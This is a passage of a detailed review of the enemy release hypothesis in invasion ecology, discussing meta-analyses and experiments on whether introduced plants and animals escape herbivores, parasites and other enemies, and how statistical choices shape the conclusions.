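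The team measured each effect with Hedges' d, the difference between the protected and exposed groups divided by the typical spread within the groups (the standard deviation). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The average of the 615 measurements was 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83).

| Environment | Plants and algae | Invertebrates | Vertebrates |
|---|---|---|---|
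| Land | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Sea | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Fresh water | 1.17 | 0.67 | 1.31 |

Enemies had the weakest effect on land plants and strong effects on all three groups of marine organisms and on freshwater plants. The estimated effect was largest for freshwater vertebrates, but it was based on few measurements, which varied widely. If results follow a bell curve, the average protected population does better than about 65% of exposed ones when d is 0.38, and better than about 88% when d is 1.17.

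Common ragweed is a land plant that has little to gain from losing its enemies. It left many of them behind when people introduced it to Europe, so a count of lost enemies would make it look like a good case for the enemy release hypothesis. But when MacDonald and Kotanen (2010) removed enemies from ragweed in its native North America, the plants barely benefited. Soil disturbance and crowding by other ragweed plants mattered much more.

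The ranking shows only where release could be large, because actual release also depends on how much enemy pressure a plant loses. Specialists attack many land plants, and an introduced plant can leave most of them behind. Generalists account for more of the feeding in water, and an introduced plant is likely to meet other generalists in its new range. As a rough illustration, an average land plant that lost all its enemy pressure would gain 0.38. A freshwater plant whose enemies had harmed it three times as much at home would gain only 0.35 if it lost 30% of that pressure.

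The exact size of the gaps is also uncertain. Because d is the difference between group means divided by the standard deviation within groups, it partly reflects how variable the measurements are. If protection raises biomass from 50 to 100 grams, d is 1.0 when the standard deviation is 50 grams and 0.4 when it is 125. Some of the difference between land plants and aquatic organisms could therefore come from patchier conditions on land. The team also treated several measurements from one study as independent, which tends to make confidence intervals too narrow.

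A more serious gap is that none of the experiments in the meta-analysis tested how much parasites limit animals, although parasites are the enemies that introduced animals most clearly lose. Most of the experiments excluded predators or herbivores, and the only pathogen studies that met the criteria were on land plants. The strong effects in the sea therefore don't show that the green crab, or the 26 animals in the earlier parasite counts, had much to gain from losing their parasites. Because the exclusion experiments were short, they would also miss most compensatory release.

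Nearly all the experiments that exclude enemies in both ranges have used land plants, despite the low figure for that group. Prior's team named two exceptions, a study of seaweeds and the gall wasp experiment. Ecologists developed much of the theory to explain plant invasions, and plants are also convenient to study because they stay in place, grow in pots, and are easy to spray and weigh. Keeping barnacle larvae away from half the crabs in an estuary would be far harder, and releasing infected crabs abroad to measure the harm would risk starting another invasion.

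This imbalance limits what we can conclude from the experiments about release in general. The meta-analysis would predict the small or absent benefits seen in land plants, and these results don't rule out large benefits in the sea. But until someone runs matching experiments there, the case that marine animals benefit from release depends on correlations like those in the green crab.

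## Introduced species compared with their native neighbours

Experiments that compare only a species' native and introduced populations cannot show whether it has an advantage over its new neighbours, which may be just as free of enemies. In a 2004 review, Colautti and colleagues found that these biogeographic comparisons disagreed with community comparisons, which set introduced species against their native neighbours.

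### Twenty-five tests

Colautti and colleagues searched ten years of ecological literature and found 25 studies that tested some part of the enemy release hypothesis. The table sorts them by design, and sorts the community studies by how many species they compared.

| Design | Studies | Supported the hypothesis | No difference | Opposite result | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biogeographic | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
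| Community, one introduced and one native species | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Community, more than two species | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 13 community studies, four found that enemies affected introduced species less than native ones, four found the reverse, and five found no difference. The four that favoured enemy release each compared only one pair of species. Any two plants differ in many ways, so one pair is weak evidence about introduced plants in general. Researchers may also choose a pair because they have already noticed that insects leave the introduced plant alone. Colautti and colleagues suspected such selection, and thought that studies finding no difference might be less likely to be published.

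The larger studies did not support the hypothesis. Clay (1995) compared 767 plants in the grass family and found that grasses native to the United States had fewer pathogen species on average than introduced ones. Agrawal and Kotanen (2003) grew 15 pairs of introduced and native plants from the same genera in a common garden. Herbivores affected some of the introduced plants less than their native relatives, but overall they tended to affect the introduced plants more. A plant's abundance or invasiveness explained little of the differences.

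This tally gives a study of 767 plants the same weight as a study of two, and "no difference" can mean that a sample was too small. All 13 community studies were about plants, so the tally doesn't cover animals in that design. The two designs also tended to measure different things. Most of the biogeographic studies recorded which enemies were present or how much damage they did, and only four excluded enemies to measure their effect. The designs may therefore disagree partly because some studies counted enemies and others measured their effect.

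### How both results can be true

Suppose a plant has 20 enemy species in its native range and eight in its introduced range, where each native plant species also has eight. A biogeographic comparison shows a 60% loss of enemies (log response ratio −0.92), while a community comparison shows no difference (log response ratio 0). Source-region bias could exaggerate the first result, but even if every count were exact, the two results would differ and both would be correct.

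Whether the plant gains an advantage depends partly on its competitors at home. Assume for simplicity that every enemy does equal harm. If the plant's old competitors also had 20 enemies each, it competed on equal terms at home and still does abroad, though it may grow larger there. If they had only eight each, the plant was at a disadvantage at home and lost that disadvantage by moving. It could then become far more common abroad than it was at home, even though enemies attack it as much as they attack its new neighbours.

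A community comparison that finds no difference doesn't rule out release from enemies. Testing for release requires comparing a plant with its neighbours in both its native and introduced ranges, and Colautti and colleagues found very few studies that had examined the same species both within communities and between ranges. They also could not rule out that introduced species tolerate the same level of attack better than native ones do. Until someone shows that they do, they argue, researchers should assume by default that introduced species are no more released from enemies than native species are.

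### Harmless introduced species

The simplest explanation in the review is that all introduced species lose enemies on the way, whether or not they become invasive. A better test would compare invasive species with harmless introduced ones, but Colautti and colleagues found no study that had done so.

Norris-Tull (2020), in *Enemy Release Hypothesis (ERH)*, summarises a study by Liu and colleagues (2007) that compared three kinds of *Eugenia*, a genus of shrubs and trees, in southern Florida. Herbivores did less damage to the invasive species than to the native one, but the invasive species did not differ in damage from an introduced species that had not become invasive. Suffering less damage than a native relative was evidently not enough to make a *Eugenia* invasive.

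Dawson and colleagues (2014) treated native, invasive and harmless introduced plants with pesticide. All three groups gained similar amounts of weight. Insects had damaged a smaller share of leaves on invasive species than on native ones, but this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for plant size. Researchers who surveyed only leaves could have inferred an advantage for invasive species that did not appear in the experiment.

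The largest comparison of this kind used botanical gardens, which grow many introduced plants that have never established in the wild. Ivison, van Kleunen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Native, Non-Naturalised Plants Suffer Less Herbivory Than Native Plants*, surveyed chewing damage on 2,752 species in 15 European gardens, from Switzerland to central Norway. They divided the introduced species into those that had naturalised in the garden's country and those that had not. If low damage helps plants to naturalise, the naturalised species should have had less damage than both the native species and the other introduced species.

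| Comparison | Result | Bayesian p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Not naturalised against native | Less damage on plants that had not naturalised | 0.002 |
| Naturalised against native | Very weak evidence of less damage on naturalised plants | 0.099 |
| Naturalised against not naturalised | No clear difference | 0.399 |

The naturalised plants suffered about as much damage as native plants, while the species that enemies clearly attacked less had not established themselves outside the gardens. Low damage therefore does not seem to distinguish plants that naturalise from those that don't.

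Ivison and colleagues also suggest that plants lose their freedom from herbivores as they become common and local insects learn to feed on them. The evidence for this is weaker. If the suggestion were right, naturalised plants should have more damage than non-naturalised ones, but the direct comparison found no clear difference. The survey also took only one observation per species in most gardens and did not measure whether the damage affected growth.

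The Chinese tallow tree gives some support to the idea that freedom from herbivores fades over time. Siemann, Rogers and DeWalt (2006; also described by Norris-Tull) planted its seedlings beside native sweetgum and hackberry in four American states. The tallow grew faster than the native species in Texas and Louisiana, where it had arrived in about 1900, but more slowly in Florida, where it had arrived in about 1865, and Georgia, where it had arrived in 1772. Across the four states, insects ate less of the tallow seedlings than of the native ones on average, but in Georgia they ate more. Four places are too few to separate the effect of an invasion's age from those of soil and climate, but the study shows that comparing an introduced species with its native neighbours could give opposite answers in different places.

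### Unfamiliar enemies

An introduced species may also be unusually vulnerable to enemies in its new region, because it has no evolved defences against them and its founders may have had too little genetic variety. Colautti and colleagues call this the "increased susceptibility hypothesis". Such a species could lose most of its enemies and still be worse off, because the few it acquires do much more harm.

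Founding groups probably lose rare defences more often than common ones, just as they tend to leave rare parasites behind. Colautti and colleagues say that nobody knows how small a founding group must be to weaken resistance. Geneticists have found signs of bottlenecks from small founding groups in many introduced species but not in others, such as the brown mussel.

There is better evidence that unfamiliar enemies harm newcomers. *Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions* (Parker, Burkepile and Hay, 2006) combined 63 field experiments that manipulated herbivores and covered more than 100 introduced plant species. Thirty-five of the experiments followed whole plant communities, and 28 followed particular introduced plants. The herbivores ranged from insects and fishes to bison and cattle.

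Georgia Tech's *Invasive Exotic Plants Helped by Natural Enemies* (2006) reports that native herbivores reduced the abundance of introduced plants by 15%, and their abundance relative to native plants by 28%. Introduced herbivores such as cattle, goats and rabbits raised the relative abundance of introduced plants by nearly 70%.

Parker and colleagues explain both results by proposing that plants are most vulnerable to generalist herbivores they did not evolve with. A European weed in North America has no particular defence against a native American grazer, and a native American plant has none against a European goat. In his 2005 dissertation, *Plant-herbivore interactions*, Parker argued that introduced plants may escape their old specialist enemies, but native generalists may then prefer to eat them. If so, introduced plants may thrive because their old generalist enemies have arrived too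 and do more harm to the native plants.

This would also explain why places can be full of introduced plants even though native herbivores can resist invasions. On most continents, settlers killed off many of the large native herbivores and replaced them with livestock. If Parker and colleagues are right, this helped introduced plants in two ways, by removing the animals that held those plants back and by bringing in animals that benefited them.

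The experiments support the first half of this argument more firmly than the second. Comparing plots with and without herbivores at one site controls for the conditions there. But sites with cattle may differ from sites with native grazers in ways that affect which plants benefit from grazing, such as how much people have disturbed the ground. The results also depend on the kind of herbivore. Native vertebrates reduced the survival of introduced plants three to five times as much as native invertebrates did, probably because large animals often kill plants while insects usually only slow their growth. A study of only leaf-eating insects could easily miss most of the resistance that Parker and colleagues found.

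If unfamiliarity is the cause, introduced plants with close native relatives should fare better, because they probably share some of their relatives' defences. Ricciardi and Ward (2006), in *Comment on "Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions"*, tested this with 91 of the experiments on native herbivores. They checked whether each introduced plant belonged to a genus with native species in the region. Native herbivores had a stronger effect on plants from genera with no native species there, with an average log response ratio 5.8 times as large.

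The ratio of 5.8 compares effects on a logarithmic scale, so it does not mean that herbivores killed 5.8 times as many plants. If herbivores reduced survival by 18% in familiar genera (a log response ratio of −0.20), an effect 5.8 times as large would reduce it by 69% (−1.16). Ricciardi and Ward found the same pattern when they analysed vertebrates and invertebrates separately, so it did not arise because larger animals happened to attack the unfamiliar plants.

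Darwin proposed the opposite, that newcomers do better where they have no close relatives, because relatives compete with them and share enemies that can easily switch hosts. Both effects may be real, but for different enemies. An insect that eats only a few related plants can move to a newcomer more easily if it already feeds on a member of the same genus. A deer doesn't need a related host nearby, so a plant's defences against deer may matter more than whether it has relatives there. Dostál and colleagues (2013) found a sign of the effect Darwin proposed in the Czech Republic, where insects were more likely to attack the fruits of introduced plants that grew near close native relatives.

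### Success despite heavier losses

Local enemies do not always stop an invader. *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities via rapid growth* reports an experiment in New Zealand with 39 grassland plant species, 19 native and 20 introduced. The team planted eight species in each of 160 large pots, in mixtures that ranged from all native to all introduced. They covered the pots with mesh cages and added herbivores to half of them. Twenty species of insects and other invertebrates became established, seven native to New Zealand and 13 introduced, and all could eat more than one kind of plant.

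Introduced plants did not attract fewer herbivores than their native neighbours or lose less weight to them, both of which would be expected if they had an advantage. Herbivores fed on introduced plants in 33% of the cases where they shared a pot, and on native plants in 24%. The average herbivore species reached 72% more total weight on introduced plants, partly because those plants were bigger, since the weight of herbivores per gram of plant did not differ between the groups.

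After a year, introduced plants weighed 31% less in pots with added herbivores than in pots without them. Herbivores had no detectable effect on the total weight of native plants. This difference between introduced and native plants was only just significant (p = 0.044) and came mainly from the roots. Above ground, herbivores reduced weight by about 20%, with no significant difference between the two groups. The team suspects that the root damage was caused by the New Zealand grass grub, a native insect whose larvae eat roots.

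Leaf damage would have been a poor measure of these losses. Chewing insects removed an average of only 4.3% of leaf tissue, and the difference between native and introduced plants was not significant (p = 0.062). Leaf scores also exclude damage from insects that suck sap or eat roots. This is a good reason to estimate the effects of competitors, above-ground enemies and below-ground enemies separately, as Sheppard and colleagues do in a 2026 meta-analysis.

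Introduced plants still made up a larger share of the total weight than of the number planted, with or without added herbivores. The averages show how a plant can lose nearly a third of its weight and remain dominant. Without added herbivores, an average introduced plant weighed 5.7 times as much as an average native one, so introduced plants would make up 85% of the total weight in a pot with equal numbers of each. With added herbivores, they weighed 3.8 times as much and would make up 79%. Individual plants varied so much that neither ratio was statistically significant, but the introduced plants' disproportionate share of the total weight was.

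The team attributes this dominance to fast growth, which is plausible, but the experiment did not vary growth rate separately from origin. Many of the introduced species were fast-growing plants of disturbed ground, while many of the native ones grow slowly and may invest more in defence. A one-year trial is likely to favour the fast growers. The introduced plants also included six legumes, which often have palatable leaves, while the native plants included only one.

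The experiment excluded mammals and the predators that normally eat some of the insects. It also took place only in the introduced range, so it cannot show what the plants gained by leaving their specialist enemies behind. An introduced plant might grow fast partly because it no longer needs to use resources on defences against those specialists. The experiment does show that a plant can dominate its neighbours even when local herbivores harm it more than they harm its neighbours.

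### Enemies that hurt competitors more

An invader can also benefit from bringing an enemy with it, if the enemy harms the invader's competitors more than the invader itself. Colautti and colleagues call this the "enemy of my enemy" hypothesis. American crayfish carried a fungal parasite to Europe that wiped out most native crayfish populations. Grey squirrels from North America brought a virus to Britain that is much more dangerous to native red squirrels than to greys, and seems to be helping the greys replace them. Both invaders would probably have been less successful if they had left these enemies behind.

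A predator can have a similar effect. The brown tree snake and a lizard it had evolved alongside reached Guam in separate introductions. With the lizard as a food supply, the snakes hunted native animals that had no experience of them and eliminated more than a dozen species of birds, reptiles and bats.

Enemies can even help the host they attack. People imported two species of gall fly to the United States to control spotted knapweed, an invasive plant. The flies' larvae live in its flower heads. Native deer mice began eating the larvae, which made up as much as 86% of their diet, and too few flies survived to control the knapweed. While eating the larvae, the mice also swallowed knapweed seeds and spread them. Researchers later found living seeds in the droppings of great horned owls that had apparently eaten the mice.

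These cases complicate community comparisons, because an introduced species can suffer less than its neighbours without having lost any enemies. If an introduced parasite harms native species more than its original host, the results will look like enemy release even though the parasite is still present. Colautti and colleagues note that most of the community studies they reviewed did not separate attacks by native enemies from attacks by introduced ones.

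These cases do not show how common the effect is. In the New Zealand experiment, researchers looked for it by measuring how many herbivores each plant shared with its neighbours. By this measure, introduced plants had 14 times as much potential as native plants to harm their neighbours by feeding shared herbivores. But plants that were more exposed to shared herbivores did not have more leaf damage, and the researchers found no sign that the sharing itself reduced the plants' weight. The effect might take longer than a year to appear, since herbivores first have to build up on one plant and then spread to others.

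Walsh-Antzak and Erickson (2025) found a clearer advantage in a laboratory experiment on the African fig fly, reported in *Strength of Enemy Release From Parasitoids Is Context Dependent*. The fly comes from tropical Africa, reached Florida by 2005 and has since spread through eastern North America, where its numbers in orchards can grow faster than those of related flies. They tested whether a parasitoid wasp, which lays its eggs in the larvae of many kinds of fly, helps the fig fly compete.

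Researchers put equal numbers of fig fly larvae and larvae of one rival species into vials of food, with 50 or 150 larvae per vial. They left three female and three male wasps in each of half the vials for a day, then counted the adult flies that emerged.

| Rival species | Larvae per vial | Higher survival without wasps | Higher survival with wasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Drosophila hydei* | 50 | Neither | Neither |
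| *Drosophila hydei* | 150 | *Drosophila hydei* | Fig fly |
| *Drosophila simulans* | 50 | Fig fly | Fig fly |
| *Drosophila simulans* | 150 | Neither | Fig fly |

Wasps changed the outcome only in the crowded vials, where the fig fly lost to one rival and drew with the other without wasps, but beat both when wasps were present. The fig fly is still vulnerable to wasps. When it had a vial to itself, they reduced the number of adults that emerged, and no more than half the larvae survived. Its advantage seems to come from the wasps attacking other species first. After one hour with wasps, survival had fallen in *Drosophila simulans* but not significantly in the fig fly, and after eight hours it had fallen in both. In a crowded vial, the wasps may run out of time or eggs before they attack the fig fly.

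The fig flies' advantage is only relative to their rivals. In the crowded vials with *Drosophila hydei*, about the same proportion of fig flies survived with wasps as without them, but far fewer *D. hydei* survived when wasps were present. The fig flies probably did not get more food, because a larva with a wasp inside it keeps eating until it pupates. They would benefit in the next generation, when fewer rival adults would lay eggs.

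Walsh-Antzak and Erickson treat this as support for enemy release under some conditions, and it does support enemy release in the community sense. But they did not compare the introduced fig flies with those in Africa, so the experiment does not show that the species lost any enemies by moving. Its rivals are not native to North America either, but they have been widespread in the eastern United States since at least 1921, so they have had much longer to adapt to the local wasps.

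The role of crowding is also uncertain. Every vial with wasps had three females, so each female had about 17 larvae to attack in the sparse vials and 50 in the crowded ones. The fig fly may have won because there were more larvae per wasp rather than because the larvae were crowded. In an orchard, a large supply of larvae could produce more wasps within a few weeks, and the fig fly might then lose the protection its rivals had given it.

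## Meta-analyses of plants and the insects that eat them

Comparisons of introduced and native plants have given different results partly because some researchers study insects while others study fungi, grazing mammals or soil organisms. Ecologists have tried to get a clearer answer by focusing on plant-eating insects, the best-studied enemies, and pooling the results in meta-analyses. Earlier reviews, like Colautti and colleagues' tally of 25 studies, mostly counted how many studies supported the enemy release hypothesis, while a meta-analysis also estimates how large the differences are.

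### Which insects stay behind

In 2006 the ecologists Hong Liu and Peter Stiling pooled published studies of plants and their herbivores, comparing plants in their native and introduced ranges, and invasive plants with native species of the same genus. Plants had significantly fewer insect species in their introduced ranges. The reduction was disproportionately large among specialists and among insects that feed on flowers, fruits or seeds.

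The results for damage were less clear. Native plants had more damage than their invasive relatives, but plants had only marginally more damage in their native range than abroad. Liu and Stiling thought this was probably because few studies had measured damage in both ranges.

Keane and Crawley's version of the hypothesis predicts a loss of specialists, but that loss need not reduce damage much. Suppose ten specialists each eat 0.2% of a plant's leaves and five generalists each eat 1.6%. If the plant leaves all the specialists behind and meets five similar generalists abroad, it loses two-thirds of its insect species, but leaf damage falls only from 10% to 8%.

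Losing seed-eaters could matter more. The nodding thistle's population, for example, grew much faster when researchers removed its seed-eaters. Liu and Stiling found too few studies of plant populations to say how common such cases are. They called for experiments that exclude herbivores and follow a plant through every stage of its life.

In *A review and meta-analysis of the enemy release hypothesis* (2016), a larger meta-analysis, Kim Meijer and colleagues object that the 2006 analysis covered few plant species and mixed anecdotal observations with many years of field data. Liu, Stiling and colleagues also recommend including harmless introduced plants in such comparisons, since these may have few insects too.

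### Resistance and tolerance

A plant can cope with enemies by avoiding damage, which ecologists call resistance, or by performing well despite damage, which they call tolerance. Toxins and tough leaves provide resistance, while stored reserves that let a plant regrow its leaves provide tolerance. As a rough approximation:

loss of performance = damage × loss per unit of damage

A plant that loses 20% of its leaf area makes 10% fewer seeds if each 1% of leaf lost reduces its seed production by 0.5%. A plant that loses only 5% of its leaf area also makes 10% fewer seeds if each 1% lost reduces its seed production by 2%. A survey of leaf damage would make the first plant look four times as badly affected as the second.

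Colautti and colleagues had left open whether introduced plants tolerate attack better than native ones. Chun, van Kleunen and Dawson (2010), in *The role of enemy release, tolerance and resistance in plant invasions*, tested this in a meta-analysis of invasive and native species. Overall, enemies did not damage the invasive species less than the native ones. They also reduced the invasive species' performance more, so Chun and colleagues concluded that invasive species were less tolerant. But when enemies were present, the two groups performed about equally well.

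These last two results can both be true. If native plants weigh 60 grams when protected from enemies and 50 when exposed, and invasive plants weigh 75 grams when protected and 50 when exposed, then the native plants lose a sixth of their weight to enemies and the invasive plants lose a third. Both end up the same size because the invasive plants would have been larger without enemies. Real invasive plants may not follow this pattern, since the two averages may come from different sets of studies.

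Chun and colleagues infer that escaping enemies may not always improve a plant's performance. But their averages are a weak test of that link, because the invasive species had not escaped damage. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that invasive plants are generally more resistant or tolerant than their neighbours.

The conclusion about tolerance also depends on researchers measuring all the damage. In the New Zealand experiment in *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities via rapid growth*, leaf damage poorly predicted how much weight introduced plants lost, because most of the loss was from the roots. An analyst with only the leaf scores and weights would wrongly conclude that these plants tolerated damage poorly.

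A more direct way to measure tolerance is to plot performance against damage and look at the slope. A negative slope means damaged plants do worse, a flat one means they make up for the damage completely, and a positive one means they more than make up for it. Schultheis (2015), in *The Role of Biotic Interactions in Biological Invasions*, used this method in field experiments with more than 50 plant species. Invasive species were no more tolerant than native species or harmless introduced ones.

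Slopes from the field can be misleading if insects prefer the largest plants, because damage will then seem harmless or even helpful. Schultheis avoided this problem in another experiment by clipping some plants and leaving others whole, so that insects didn't determine which plants lost tissue. In the same experiment, Schultheis grew 18 species with and without a competing grass, and concluded that competitive ability, rather than tolerance, may explain why introduced plants outdo native ones.

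Chun and colleagues also found that how invasive species fared relative to native ones did not depend on whether the two were closely related. Ricciardi and Ward found that native herbivores did much more harm to introduced plants from genera with no native species than to other introduced plants. These results may not conflict, because Ricciardi and Ward compared introduced plants with one another, while Chun and colleagues compared invasive species with native ones. The introduced species that Chun and colleagues studied were also all invasive, so they may have left out many of the introduced plants that herbivores harmed most.

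### Sixty-eight datasets

Meijer and colleagues included only plants and plant-eating insects because they reasoned that a narrower question might give more consistent answers. They found 68 datasets in 44 articles published between 1974 and 2015, covering more than 700 plant species. They treated insect diversity (the number of insect species), insect load (the number of individual insects) and herbivory (the amount of damage) as separate measurements.

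They expressed each difference as a standardised mean difference, like the one Prior's team used for native enemy effects, but based on variation among plant species. In the table, positive values mean more insects or damage on native plants, or on plants in their native range.

| Measurement | Design | Datasets found | Datasets with a higher native value | Datasets pooled | Average difference (95% interval) | p-value |
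|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect species | Community | 22 | 19 | 16 | 0.67 (0.46 to 0.89) | <0.001 |
| Insect species | Biogeographic | 11 | 11 | 4 | 1.59 (−0.19 to 3.37) | 0.08 |
| Insect individuals | Community | 14 | 10 | 10 | 0.29 (about −0.1 to 0.7) | 0.15 |
| Insect individuals | Biogeographic | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.58 (0.05 to 1.10) | 0.03 |
| Damage | Community | 13 | 10 | 8 | 0.91 (−1.89 to 3.70) | 0.32 |
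| Damage | Biogeographic | 4 | 4 | 0 | Not calculated | Not calculated |

The interval for insect individuals in the community design has been corrected. The published upper limit is 0.17, which is below the average, but the lower limit and the p-value both imply about 0.7. The paper's abstract also misreports the biogeographic results. It describes the difference in insect species as significant, though the p-value was 0.08, and omits the significant difference in insect individuals.

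The best-supported result is that native plants have more insect species than introduced plants in the same place. All 16 pooled datasets showed a difference in this direction. If the numbers of insect species follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations means that the average native plant has more insect species than about 75% of introduced ones.

Meijer and colleagues explain this by noting that most plant-eating insects feed on one genus or even one species of plant, so few can feed on an introduced plant. Those that can may become very numerous because they face little competition. An introduced plant could therefore have few insect species but as many individual insects as its neighbours. Insects that have switched to introduced plants include a leaf beetle in western Europe, which moved from native rowan to black cherry, and the apple maggot fly, which moved from hawthorn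 to apple after people brought apples to North America.

One of the paper's peer reviewers objected to calling these cases host shifts, according to PeerJ's published *Review History*. The reviewer argued that the insects had added a new host while keeping the old one, and only later split into separate populations. The published paper still calls them shifts. The distinction matters for enemy release because an insect that keeps its old host can maintain its numbers there and keep attacking the new one even when it is scarce.

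### Which comparisons count

Meijer and colleagues left 26 of the 68 datasets out of their averages because each included only one native or only one introduced plant species, and variation among species can't be measured from one species. This excluded all four biogeographic datasets on damage, including Wolfe's survey of white campion and the Norway maple study by Adams and colleagues. All four showed more damage in the native range.

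The same reviewer questioned this rule, writing that meta-analysis should make it possible to use small studies, perhaps by weighting them by the number of plants, and that biogeographic studies often cover only one species. The reviewer accepted the revised paper, in which Meijer and colleagues kept the rule. They could have used variation among individual plants or sites instead, but the result would then have described a few well-studied plants rather than introduced plants in general.

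In all 11 biogeographic datasets on insect diversity from single-species studies, there were more insect species in the native range. This result needs caution because at least two of the datasets came from surveys connected with biological control, which can inflate the native count.

The reviewers raised other points that affected the final paper:

- One said that the paper overstated the result with a p-value of 0.08. The published results section calls it a non-significant trend, though the abstract still calls it significant.
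- One asked what "level of herbivory" meant. The published definition covers the share of leaves with damage, the percentage of each leaf damaged and differences in leaf biomass. These can differ greatly, since a plant with a tiny hole in every leaf has 100% of its leaves damaged but has lost very little tissue.
- One wanted Meijer's own unpublished field data either explained or removed. The final version keeps them and explains that the team shook low branches over a sheet for ten seconds and counted the plant-eating insects that fell. They sampled eight native and four introduced species in the Netherlands and found almost no difference (0.13).

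The choice of plants to pair also affects the result. Comparing species from the same genus removes many differences that have nothing to do with being introduced. Agrawal and colleagues (2005) compared 14 native and 14 introduced plants in pairs from the same genera, and the standardised difference in insect species was only 0.08. It was 0.77 in the largest dataset, which compared leaf-mining and gall-making insects on 102 native and 49 introduced island plants. The two studies covered different insects and places, so relatedness may not explain the gap, but it remains a possible explanation if a meta-analysis pools them without accounting for it.

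Biogeographic studies should avoid this problem by comparing each plant with itself. But the widths of the published intervals match a calculation that treats the plants in the two ranges as separate groups, which loses much of the benefit of that comparison. Suppose one plant has 100 insect species at home and 50 abroad, and another has ten at home and five abroad. Both have lost half their insect species, which gives each a log response ratio of −0.69. But the two plants differ so much that the standardised difference between the ranges is only about 0.5, which would be far from significant with two plants.

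Standardising also makes the sizes of differences hard to interpret. In one dataset, native trees had 4,902 more insects on average than introduced trees, a standardised difference of 0.56. In another, native plants had 1.58 more, but the standardised difference was 1.10 because the plants within each group varied less.

The pooled result for damage depends heavily on one extreme case of this kind. A dataset from the *Eugenia* study in Florida, with two native and four introduced plants, had a raw difference of 0.14 but a standardised difference of 10.28. The next highest standardised difference was 1.11. Without the *Eugenia* dataset, the average falls from 0.91 to between 0.2 and 0.3, depending on the method, and is still not significant. There is therefore little reason to expect a bigger sample to confirm a benefit as large as 0.91.

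### Weighting

Meijer and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true difference varies from one dataset to another. Each dataset gets this weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (v + τ²)

Here v is the dataset's sampling variance, which is smaller when the dataset includes more plant species, and τ² is the variance of the true differences between datasets. If τ² is near zero, large datasets dominate the average. If τ² is much larger than v, every dataset counts about equally.

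The biogeographic average for insect species depends heavily on how the datasets are weighted. One dataset had 12 plant species and a difference of 0.31, while the other three had two species each and differences of 0.66, 3.10 and 4.64. Weighting by sampling variance alone would give the largest dataset nearly 80% of the weight and produce an average of about 0.7. The published average of 1.59 comes from a random-effects model, which gives that dataset less than 40%. Allowing for real variation is reasonable because plants do differ, but the average then depends mostly on the six plants in the smaller datasets.

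Another problem is that some papers supplied several datasets. *Phytophagous Insects on Native and Non-Native Host Plants*, an earlier paper by Meijer's team, supplied ten of the 42 pooled datasets, and a 1982 study of tree insects supplied six. Together these two papers supplied six of the eight datasets in the biogeographic averages. Results from one paper share methods, observers and often sites, so if something about a paper makes its differences unusually large, that error enters the average several times. As in the meta-analysis by Prior's team, counting these results as independent also tends to make the intervals too narrow. This especially weakens the significant result for insect individuals, because it comes from only four datasets and its p-value was 0.03.

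Analysts can average the results within each paper, choose one of them, or use a hierarchical model, which treats results from the same study as related. Schultheis ran both a traditional and a hierarchical meta-analysis, along with a vote count, to see whether the method changed the answer. Sheppard, Brian and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions*, used only one measure when a paper reported several for the same aspect of performance. They chose it by an order of preference set in advance, which ranked measures of whole populations above measures of individual plants.

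### Numbers, damage and performance

The more recent *Non‐Native Plants Attain Native Levels of Microherbivory Richness With Time* supports the difference in insect numbers and gives a better idea of its size. Native woody plants have an average of 6.2 species of microherbivore, or small plant-eater, while introduced woody plants have 2.2. For non-woody plants, the averages are 4.1 and 1.8. Introduced plants catch up as time passes and their ranges expand, so a comparison made up mostly of recent arrivals will find a larger shortage than one made up mostly of old ones.

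The evidence on damage depends more on which introduced plants researchers include. Ivison and colleagues found less chewing damage on introduced than on native plants in botanical gardens when they grouped all the introduced species together (p = 0.004). They analysed each garden separately because survey methods differed, accounted for how closely the plants were related, and then pooled the 15 results. They found strong evidence of lower damage on introduced plants in four gardens and no evidence of the reverse in any garden.

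Galmán and colleagues also accounted for relatedness, so relatedness can't explain why their global survey found no difference. Average leaf losses were also similar for invasive plants and other introduced plants, at 5% and 6%. Only seven of the 172 introduced populations in their sample were plants that had not naturalised, whereas most of the introduced species in the botanical gardens had not naturalised. The two results are compatible if low damage is common among introduced plants in general but not among established ones.

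Neither average measures how much damage a given plant escaped by moving. The biogeographic evidence on damage is more relevant to that question, and it consists of the four single-species datasets that Meijer and colleagues could not pool and a few later studies. In one of the later studies, Xirocostas and colleagues found roughly seven times as much leaf damage in Europe as in Australia. Large falls in damage clearly happen, but there are too few of these studies to tell how typical they are.

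Experiments show that enemies still reduce the performance of introduced plants, but they don't show that these plants have escaped their enemies. Sheppard and colleagues pooled 240 experiments on how native communities hold back introduced plants, 90 of which tested enemies that attack above ground, including insects, grazing mammals and leaf fungi. These enemies significantly reduced introduced plants' performance, though less than competition from native plants did. In the 62 studies that also included native plants, native communities held back introduced and native species about equally. Because this comparison combines enemies with competition, insects alone could still affect the two groups differently.

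Sheppard and colleagues also found that native communities' overall effect on introduced plants weakened at first with the plants' time in the region, and strengthened again only after about 200 years. If the number of enemies determined how well plants did, the effect should have grown steadily as insects accumulated. The overall effect also includes competition, though, and the plants that did worst may have died out early, leaving hardier ones among those introduced long ago. Still, the number of insect species on a plant is evidently a poor guide to how strongly its new community limits it.

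The averages for insect species, individuals and damage also come largely from different plants. Only two papers supplied all three measurements to Meijer and colleagues' pooled community comparisons. One studied five native and five introduced species of *Senecio*, a genus in the daisy family. The standardised difference was 0.05 for insect species, −0.20 for individuals and 1.11 for damage. None of these differences was significant with so few plants, but they show why finding fewer insect species on one set of plants doesn't establish that damage is lower on another.

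To test whether less damage improves performance, researchers must measure both on the same plants and remove the enemies from some of them. Dawson, Bottini and colleagues did this in a Swiss garden with seven invasive, eight harmless introduced and 14 native species (*Little evidence for release from herbivores as a driver of plant invasiveness*). This was the pesticide experiment in which all three groups gained similar amounts of weight despite the difference in leaf damage.

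## Syntheses across all groups of organisms

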